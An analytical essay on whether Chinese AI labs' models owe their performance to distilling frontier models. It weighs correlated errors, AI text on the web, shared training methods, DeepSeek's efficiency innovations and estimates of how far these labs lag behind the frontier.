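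Shared mistakes are easier to measure than shared style. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

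Shared data probably explains only part of that excess, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70% of mistakes and the other two attract 15% each, two models with nothing in common would still choose the same wrong answer on about 54% (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²) of the questions they both get wrong.

To separate shared data from distillation, a tester can add older models to the comparison. If models that finished training before the suspected teacher existed give the same answer as the follower, the follower could have learned it without the teacher. A tester can also search Common Crawl for the matching passage. If it is there, the follower could have learned it from the web, though few labs publish enough about their data for anyone to confirm that it did.

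### AI-generated text on the web

A lab that trains on a recent web crawl also trains on answers that people have posted online from ChatGPT and other models. This fits the literal definition of distillation, but the lab didn't choose the teacher model, and no provider would find a suspicious account.

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 scans made between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI-text detectors on the pages and corrected the counts for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and then by 8.1 points a year. These rates imply that the share was about 11% in January 2025, when DeepSeek released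 R1.

The share of AI text in a lab's training data could be higher or lower than the estimate, which counts pages rather than tokens and includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. Labs also filter heavily, and many still use older scans with less AI text. The estimate doesn't distinguish between models, so it can't show how much of the text came from any one frontier lab.

DeepSeek has described this problem in its own data. In exchanges with the referees of their September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the model's developers addressed the accusation that it had learned from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), they said R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model, like most others, had trained on the web and so had taken in whatever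 AI-generated text was there.

In a longer statement in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, DeepSeek says that it trained its base model, V3-Base, only on "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data. It adds that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base might have gained knowledge from those models this way.

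That could have helped R1's reinforcement learning, which builds on the starting model's successes. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that V3-Base was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o on the reasoning problems, and that the scraped data may be part of the reason. Nobody has measured how much the scraped data contributed.

DeepSeek's statements also don't explain where some of R1's training data came from. R1 trained on some of the non-reasoning examples that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3, but the denial to the referees covered only reasoning examples, and the statement about web pages and e-books covered only the base model. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so outsiders have to take both statements on trust. The web-page explanation suits DeepSeek because it would account for a resemblance to OpenAI's models without any misconduct,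 but it is also plausible, given how much AI text was already online.

Timing offers one check on whether contamination explains a resemblance. AI text takes a while to spread across the web and into a lab's training data, so contamination should make a follower resemble models that people have used for a year or more. It is a poor explanation for a resemblance to a model released a few weeks before the follower's data collection ended. The possible traces of o1 in R1 are harder for DeepSeek to attribute to contamination, because OpenAI released the first version of o1 only four months before R1.

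The language and subject matter in which a follower resembles a teacher can also help identify the cause. In August 2026, about 33% of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 17% of pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. A follower that picked up a teacher's habits from the web should therefore show them most in English and in prose like that on commercial websites. If it shows them mainly in long coding sessions with tools, where Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated, distillation is the better explanation. A more direct test would be to train two small models in the same way, one on web text from before 2022 and the other on recent web text, and measure how much closer the second comes to each frontier model.

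### Similar training methods

Labs also train their models towards similar goals. They all want high scores on the same benchmarks, and they use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and answers that people like. Two labs that reward the same behaviour may produce models that behave alike, even if they train on different data.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are when a question has no single right answer. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each. In the main comparison of 25 models, they represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and scored pairs of answers, with higher scores for closer meanings. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Different models sometimes even used the same phrases.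 When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

The reward models that labs use to score answers in training may partly explain why independent models resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of a large set of answers, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when the people disagreed about which answer was better. A lab that trains against such a model may push its own model towards one consensus answer, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this. They said the causes of the similarity were unclear, and suggested shared data or contamination by AI text as possibilities.

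Jiang and colleagues' similarity scores are also less striking than they look, because two answers to the same question share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They compared the scores with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, and now describe this comparison only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same question with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence.

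Some convergence remained after this correction. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People also make this comparison, but neither team collected human answers, so nobody knows how much more alike the models' answers are than human writers' would be.

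Measures of shared mistakes point the same way. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that would not rise simply because two accurate models both get most questions right. Theirs compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

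Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the chance that the two models choose the same answer when each draws from its own probabilities. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 50% on questions with ten choices. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer 25% of the time and on one of the nine wrong ones another 2.8%, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.278. If the two agree 45% of the time, κ is 0.172/0.722, or about 0.24, where 0 would mean no more agreement than chance.

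Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared the models within each group, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and switching to a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. On the Stanford leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company had the larger effect, adding 6.6 points compared with about 5 for accuracy.

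To limit the influence of distillation, Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. This excluded pairs in which a company had trained a small model on its own large one, but kept any pairs in which one developer had trained on another's outputs. The trend was stronger among models that had been through instruction training. Similar post-training could explain this, but so could widespread training on the same frontier models' answers. The study therefore shows that capable models from different companies resemble each other, but not that they would without distillation.

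Comparing the follower's model with a later model from an unconnected lab could give a rough measure of how much resemblance shared data and methods produce on their own, because the follower cannot have learned from a model that did not yet exist. If the follower's model is much closer to the suspected teacher, shared data and methods probably do not fully explain the resemblance. This comparison requires that the later lab did not train on outputs from the follower's model or the suspected teacher, and it is becoming hard to find a lab that certainly meets that condition.

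### Learning from an open model

A lab can also take on a closed model's habits by distilling from an open model that learned them first, without contacting the closed model's provider.

Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, is the clearest example of a frontier-scale model with an openly acknowledged teacher. Its developers used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka writes that they used this data for supervised fine-tuning at the start of post-training, then used most of the post-training compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

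Moonshot, in turn, is one of the labs that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude. If K2.5 was trained on Claude's answers, some of Claude's habits may have reached Inkling. Public evidence doesn't establish that K2.5 was trained this way, and Inkling showed no clear pull towards Claude in the Kimi K3 study. Perhaps K2.5 had few of Claude's habits to pass on, or Inkling's own reinforcement learning removed them.

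If Inkling had resembled Claude, a tester who considered only closed models as possible teachers would have named Claude, wrongly blamed Thinking Machines for collecting its outputs, and gotten the date wrong too. Suppose Moonshot collected Claude's answers in the autumn of 2025 and released K2.5 the following January, and Thinking Machines generated its examples from K2.5 in the spring. The contact with Claude would then predate Inkling's training examples by about half a year, and Anthropic would find nothing in its records of Thinking Machines' accounts. Closing Moonshot's accounts in February would not have stopped Thinking Machines from using K2.5, because its weights were already public.

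The strength of the resemblance doesn't show whether a model learned from Claude directly or through another model. If Claude used an odd phrase in 10% of its answers and each student kept half its teacher's rate, K2.5 would use the phrase in 5% of answers and Inkling, as K2.5's student, in 2.5%. But a model trained directly on Claude's answers, mixed with plenty of other data, could also end up at 2.5%.

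A better test is to look for habits that K2.5 has and Claude lacks. A model that learned through K2.5 should show some of these as well as Claude's habits, while a model that learned only from Claude should not show K2.5's. The tester needs to know which open models to consider, and official documents may not help. In its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a form for the EU market, Thinking Machines Lab identified the models that generated its synthetic data only as "internal models and third party models". The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions K2.5 only as a comparison in the benchmark results.

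Such chains are probably common. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites a report that 69% of new adaptations of open models started from Alibaba's Qwen models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. Sequoia describes capability flowing from American closed models through Chinese open ones and back into American products. It wants American labs to sell other Western companies the right to train on their models, and its case is stronger if a lot of capability takes the Chinese route. The adaptation figures show how widely Qwen's habits could spread, but they don't measure how many of those habits came from Claude or ChatGPT.

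### When the match is to one teacher

Shared data and similar methods should make a follower's model resemble many other models. An accuser can therefore reply that these factors do not explain an unusually close match to one teacher, especially in behaviour that is rare or that the teacher's developer never published.

A high similarity score between a follower's model and one possible teacher is weak evidence of distillation by itself. In Jiang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.81 to GPT-4o, but it also had a similarity of 0.82 to a Qwen model, and GPT models scored relatively high against other model families in general. A tester should therefore report how closely the follower matches every plausible teacher.

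A shared behaviour is much better evidence of distillation if it is rare among unrelated models. Suppose 80% of a teacher's students have some habit, but so do 60% of unrelated models. Finding the habit in a follower's model would raise a 30% chance of distillation only to 36%. If 30% of students and 1% of unrelated models had it, finding it would raise the chance to 93%. Wrong answers may be a good place to look for such habits, because *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found patterns in them that were unique to each model and used these to sort models into families.

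However, the tester has to choose the habits in advance. Someone who searches through 500 habits, each found in 1% of unrelated models, should expect about five matches even with a model that had no teacher.

Even a rare habit chosen in advance may have reached the follower by another route. Some models produce more of the AI text on the web than others, and DeepSeek mentioned OpenAI's answers in particular, so contamination alone could make a follower resemble OpenAI's models most. An open model that learned mainly from Claude would pass on a resemblance to Claude to a follower that used it. Two labs might also have bought the same specialised dataset and so could share an oddity that appears nowhere on the public web.

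Similarities in unpublished behaviour, such as the style of a closed model's hidden reasoning, are harder to explain without distillation. Web crawls should contain little of that reasoning unless somebody extracted and posted it, and shared textbooks contain none. The follower's model could still have inherited the style from an open model, and two labs that both reward short reasoning might develop similarly terse styles. A match in an arbitrary detail that earns no reward would therefore be stronger evidence of distillation than a match in length.

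Kim and colleagues found an extreme match by accident. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both answered about 22% of the Stanford leaderboard's questions wrongly, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. They therefore differed on about four of some 3,100 questions, compared with over 1,200 for an average pair of models. Shared web data can't plausibly explain that. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. One may have been built from the other under a private licence, or the leaderboard may have recorded the same model's answers twice, but the answers alone cannot show which.

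## What follower labs invented themselves

Follower labs have published many methods of their own. The best documented come from DeepSeek, and most reduce the computing power or memory a model needs. Such savings could partly explain how a lab with few chips stays close behind the frontier without distillation. How much they explain depends on how large they are and whether the frontier labs have them too.

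### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often express the value of a new method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra training compute that the older method would need to match it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it by comparing two models trained with the same compute *C*, one using the older method and one using the new method. They then estimate *C*′, the compute that the older method would need to equal the new method's score:

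$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

If the older method would need five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

An innovation's measured value depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one way of training a model to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions, and nothing on many other language tasks. The value can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's gain was a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one.

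The cleanest way to measure the gain from a method is an ablation, in which researchers train two models that differ only in that method. If both models learn from the same data, distilled text in that data can't by itself explain why one does better. Comparing two companies' finished models doesn't rule out distillation as the explanation.

### Storing and reading less of the text

As a model generates text, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens. For each earlier token, every attention head (one of many parallel units in a layer) stores a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. These keys and values make up the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text and limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once.

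DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the key-value cache. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model stores one compressed list of numbers for each token, from which it reconstructs all the keys and values, plus a small key that records the token's position. In a layer with 128 heads, where each key and value contains 128 numbers, ordinary attention stores 32,768 numbers per token. With a compressed list of 512 numbers and a position key of 64, MLA stores 576, about one fifty-seventh as many.

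MLA doesn't seem to make a model learn better. *Unifying Mixture of Experts and Multi-Head Latent Attention for Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained with almost equal compute had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 8.54 with ordinary attention and 8.58 with MLA. In a related model with 54 million parameters, halving the stored list barely raised perplexity, from 7.35 to 7.39, but shrinking it to an eighth raised it to 8.89. MLA's compute-equivalent gain in training is therefore probably close to 1, at least in small models, and its benefit is the memory it saves when the model runs.

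Sparse attention saves computation by attending to only part of the earlier text. With ordinary attention, a text twice as long requires about four times as many comparisons between tokens. DeepSeek's version ranks the earlier entries with a scoring step that needs little computation, then applies full attention only to the highest-ranked entries.

The company's next main model, described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), combines this with compression. Some layers merge the cache entries of small groups of tokens and then select the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge much larger groups and read every merged entry. All layers also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of the smaller V4-Flash model select 512 entries each, and another 20 read a cache compressed by a factor of 128.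 On a million-token text, those 20 layers would each read about 7,800 merged entries.

DeepSeek estimates that, for a text of a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. These figures come only from DeepSeek, and the savings are smaller for short texts.

Estimates of how much compute sparse attention saves in training vary widely. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) puts its compute-equivalent gain at 4.8 to 7, based on other researchers' results. In the paper's own tests of an older form of sparse attention, the gain was 0.52 in a model with about 50 million parameters and 0.96 in one with about 110 million, so it made training less efficient in both. The estimate of 7 comes from a DeepSeek study that measured how much faster the attention calculation ran on long texts. If attention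 takes up 30% of training time and runs seven times faster, training as a whole runs only about 1.35 times faster (1/(0.7 + 0.3/7)).

### Fewer active parameters and fewer digits

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, or 5.5%, per token.

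DeepSeek's contribution was to make the experts smaller and more numerous. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a layer that picks 2 of 16 experts, which allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and picking 8 of 64 takes the same computation but allows over 4 billion combinations, so each expert can specialise more. The design also keeps a few experts active for every token to hold common knowledge.

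In DeepSeek's own tests, its mixture-of-experts model with 2 billion parameters performed about as well as a model built on GShard, an earlier Google design, that used 1.5 times the computation. A 16-billion-parameter version matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, with about 40% of the computation. That is roughly a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, but it includes the benefit of using a mixture of experts at all, an idea that dates from 1991. The GShard comparison is therefore the fairer measure of DeepSeek's own contribution.

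Outside estimates of the gain from mixture of experts as a whole range from a factor of 2, which Gundlach and colleagues take from the literature, to the factor of 7 to 11 given by Sanderson and colleagues. The 11 comes from comparing the chip hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that other differences, including the chips and other improvements in method, affect this comparison. Any frontier outputs in V3's training data would also affect it, so the 11 can't be taken to measure innovation alone.

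DeepSeek also trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for much of the work, where developers commonly use 16-bit numbers. This halves the memory those numbers take up and lets suitable chips process them faster, but rounding errors can build up. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's techniques, describes DeepSeek's own check on two test models, in which the 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss. The check suggests that the method did little harm, but it doesn't measure how much computing time the method saved.

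### GRPO and R1-Zero

In reinforcement learning, the developer needs to know whether an attempt went better than expected. A common approach trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward, which takes additional memory and computation. DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value model, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes. The model attempts each question several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward *r* with the average for the group:

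$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct attempts score +1.73 and the others −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the correct ones. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. The saving from dropping the value model follows from the design, but only an ablation could show whether GRPO also produces a better model.

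DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, an experimental model released alongside R1. It started from the pretrained model V3-Base and skipped supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a program could check, supplied no example reasoning traces, and rewarded correct answers and a required format. DeepSeek reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%, and that it began to write longer reasoning and check its own steps. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples.

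R1-Zero is good evidence that a lab can train a strong reasoning model without copying a teacher's traces in post-training, but it doesn't show that its base model, V3-Base, was independent of frontier models. V3-Base already solved some of the problems before reinforcement learning began, and the answers from OpenAI's models in its web data may have helped. To find out, a lab could repeat the reinforcement learning on a base model trained only on text from before 2022. If that model improved as much, the OpenAI answers were probably unnecessary.

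The experiment also can't show that DeepSeek would have tried this method without OpenAI's example. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a blog post written shortly after R1's release, guesses that DeepSeek began serious work on R1 only after OpenAI announced o1, which had taken OpenAI years of research.

### Lower cost and higher capability

A cheaper model isn't necessarily more capable. Shortly after R1's release, companies offered access to it for about a thirtieth of what OpenAI charged for o1, according to the same blog post, but R1 was somewhat less capable. V3's famous training bill of about $5.6 million covers only the final training and leaves out earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's own report.

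Moonshot's Kimi K3 was near the frontier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents, and that Moonshot did not price it as a discount substitute. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Savings per token can make such a large model affordable to train, but they don't by themselves explain why it performs well.

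A lab with a fixed number of chips can turn compute savings into capability by training a larger model or training for longer. Researchers call training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods "effective compute". A follower with a tenth of the frontier's compute and a method that makes training 2.5 times as efficient has a quarter of the frontier's effective compute, provided the frontier labs don't have an equally good method. Even MLA may raise capability indirectly, because its smaller cache lets each chip generate more attempts at once during reinforcement learning.

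Some of DeepSeek's newer work aims more directly at capability. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its result to a list of numbers that passes through the whole model. A technique called hyper-connections widens this into several parallel lists and mixes them at every layer. If each mixing step enlarged the numbers by 10%, 60 layers would enlarge them about 300-fold, which can make training unstable. V4 restricts the mixing so that no step can enlarge the numbers overall. DeepSeek says this keeps training stable while preserving the benefit of the parallel lists.

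### Whose idea was it?

A claim of innovation is more credible if the lab has published the method, outsiders have made it work, and other developers have chosen to use it. DeepSeek largely meets the first condition. Its reports give formulas, and it has released model weights and much of its code. It says that one new program for running mixture-of-experts models is 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong alternative, and anyone with suitable chips can test the published version.

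There are also signs that outside researchers use these methods. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) aims to fit MLA into any Transformer-based language model. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* reports running V4-Flash's sparse attention in vLLM, a widely used open program, and testing a modification of it. *Complex KDA* (2026), a study with Swiss and EU funding, analyses and extends Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, which compresses the earlier text into a running memory of fixed size. Outside use shows that a method is real and worth studying, but it doesn't confirm the size of the gain the developer claimed.

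Publication also lets readers see how much of an idea came from elsewhere:

| Method in DeepSeek's models | Earlier work on the same problem | DeepSeek's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Multi-query attention (Google, 2019), which shares one set of keys and values among all heads | Compressing the keys and values |
| Fine-grained mixture of experts | Experts in language models, including Google's from 2017 | More and smaller experts |
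| 8-bit training | Research on low-precision training since at least 2017 | Use in a very large model |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Hyper-connections (ByteDance, 2025) | A limit on how the lists mix |

DeepSeek credits much of this earlier work. For V4 it also adopted a small change to attention, for which it cites OpenAI, and Muon, a training method developed elsewhere that Moonshot had adapted for large models. The additions in the table are still innovations, but crediting DeepSeek with each entire method would overstate its share.

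None of these signs can show that DeepSeek was first, because OpenAI or Anthropic may have used something like MLA years earlier without publishing it. But who was first matters less for explaining a follower's capability than whether the follower could develop the method without frontier models' outputs.

### Can a lab with less compute out-innovate its rivals?

Epoch AI cites MLA and GRPO as evidence of DeepSeek's talent, and accepts that a shortage of chips encourages labs to try risky ideas that would save a lot of computation. A frontier lab may be more cautious because its training runs are much larger, so a failed experiment in one costs more. But Epoch AI thinks labs with more compute are still likely to innovate faster. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so a lab with ten times the compute can test many more ideas and check whether they still work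 in larger models. It can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the laws for predicting how they improve with scale, and reasoning models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Epoch AI concedes, some of these inventions might not have needed much compute. We can also infer little from three famous successes about the many smaller improvements that follower labs make.

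Some methods also work better at larger scale, which favours labs with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found this for the Transformer, but most of the later improvements they tested helped small and larger models about equally. Their largest models had about 29 million parameters, and they did not test DeepSeek's methods, so their results only modestly support Epoch AI's argument.

Ideas spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. Even a lab that copied a method instantly would need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leading labs kept improving theirs. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research themselves.

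Open publication also makes a follower's advantage temporary. Suppose a follower has 10 units of compute and a frontier lab has 100. If the follower invents a method that doubles its effective compute to 20, the gap narrows from tenfold to fivefold. Once the frontier lab adopts the published method, the gap is tenfold again.

Graham Webster of Stanford rejects the claim that everything China builds in AI is effectively stolen. He told the New York Times that Chinese models "are not excellent only because of distillation" and that "there is real innovation going on", as he recounts in Transpacifica. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese labs with leading the world in efficiency research, but says they mostly use it to build products that imitate American ones. It cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who says Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing their underlying principles.

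Webster's and Epoch AI's claims can both be true. DeepSeek's methods are enough to support Webster's claim that innovation is taking place. Epoch AI's claim is about whether followers innovate faster than the frontier labs, and nobody can test that directly while the frontier labs keep most of their methods secret.

### What ablations can decide

An ablation can test a claim like Moonshot's that K3's gains come from its original architecture. Moonshot, or an outside lab with enough chips, could train two smaller models on the same data, one with K3's design and one with the design of an earlier Kimi model. If the K3 design did no better, the architecture probably wouldn't explain K3's performance, unless its benefits appear only at large scale. If it did much better, less of K3's improvement would remain for distillation to explain. Neither result would show where the training data came from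 or whether a frontier lab already had a similar design.

Measuring the combined effect of a follower's innovations also requires testing them together. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements separately, and multiplying the results predicted a combined gain of 21.7x. When they used the improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9x. Anyone who multiplied the published gains for DeepSeek's methods could overestimate their combined effect in the same way, and would then credit too much of DeepSeek's progress to innovation and too little to other causes, including distillation.

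## How far followers trail, and what release dates show

Any estimate of how much distillation has helped a follower depends on how far behind the follower is now. Outsiders estimate this lag from test scores and release dates. Their estimates for two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 ranged from just over a month to a year. Release dates may also be evidence of distillation, because a follower can learn from a frontier model only after gaining access to it.

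### From release dates to a lag

Labs release models weeks or months apart, so a follower's score rarely matches any frontier model's exactly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 estimated its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, allowing for how hard each one is. The estimate fell between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The lag is 5.3 months counted from the weaker model, which is too long because K3 scores higher, and 4.4 months counted from the stronger one, which is too short because K3 scores lower. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models and measuring the time between the lines gives 6.1 months, but a trend line can hide a sudden jump by one model.

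Epoch AI does a similar calculation for every day, working out how long ago the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day. It treats scores within one point as equal. By this measure, the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to December 2025. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The drop from seven months to four doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese labs sped up, because the newer calculation counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

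Tveit Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, chose a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones in spring 2026. The results were almost the same for Chinese models alone. Not every model has a score on every benchmark, so the researchers had Claude judge which comparisons were fair and sometimes overruled it.

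Two government bodies have estimated the gap using their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' skill at cyberattacks. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

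The newest figures don't show the lag shrinking further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity. In November, Tom's Hardware warned that the overall lag could reach nine months if stronger defences against distillation slow Chinese labs further.

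Bloomberg Intelligence was more favourable to the Chinese labs in October, finding that their models trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. But that 2.3-point gap could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

### How much the choice of test matters

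A single model's lag can vary widely between tests. The table shows results for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. They come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* and AISI. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, so its figure is the time since GPT-5.2's release.

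| Test | Reported by | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| Tests in four fields | CAISI | about 6 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | AISI | just under 7 months |
| WeirdML, unusual machine-learning tasks (private) | Hindustan Times | about 7 months |
| SimpleBench, trick questions (private) | Hindustan Times | 12 months |

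Kimi K3's lag also depends on the index. scaling01 put it at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Coding and agent tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is particularly good at coding.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers trail. The questions are available online, so a lab may train on them by accident or practise similar tasks on purpose. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found a lag of eight months on tests it had chosen before seeing the results. V4 Pro scored 5 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on a public test of software engineering and 16 points below it on a private one.

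Tuning to public tests can't explain every good result. GLM-5.2 was already out when Artificial Analysis introduced a test of office work on 19 June, so it could not have trained for that test. GLM-5.2 still beat a two-month-old OpenAI model, Hindustan Times reports. Private tests may also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and Tveit Ihle and colleagues warn that faulty hosting can lower the scores. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag CAISI found, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results.

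Estimates of how much distillation contributed depend heavily on the choice of test. The Institute for Progress estimates that the American advantage in computing power would produce a lag of 13 months. On that estimate, an observed lag of five months on public tests means that followers have erased eight months of the lead, while an observed lag of nine months on private tests means that they have erased four.

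### Models that labs hold back

Release dates don't show how long a lab has had a model. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a model and Zhipu takes days. Zhipu can use the extra time to keep improving its benchmark scores. He thinks this is probably the largest reason Chinese labs stay near the frontier.

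Suppose an American lab releases a model three months after finishing it, and a follower releases a comparable model five months after that release, having finished it two weeks earlier. The follower then finished its model 7.5 months after the American lab did. That gap is the better figure for comparing the two labs' research, but the American model's release date matters more for judging whether the follower distilled it, because outsiders normally can't query a model until its developer offers access.

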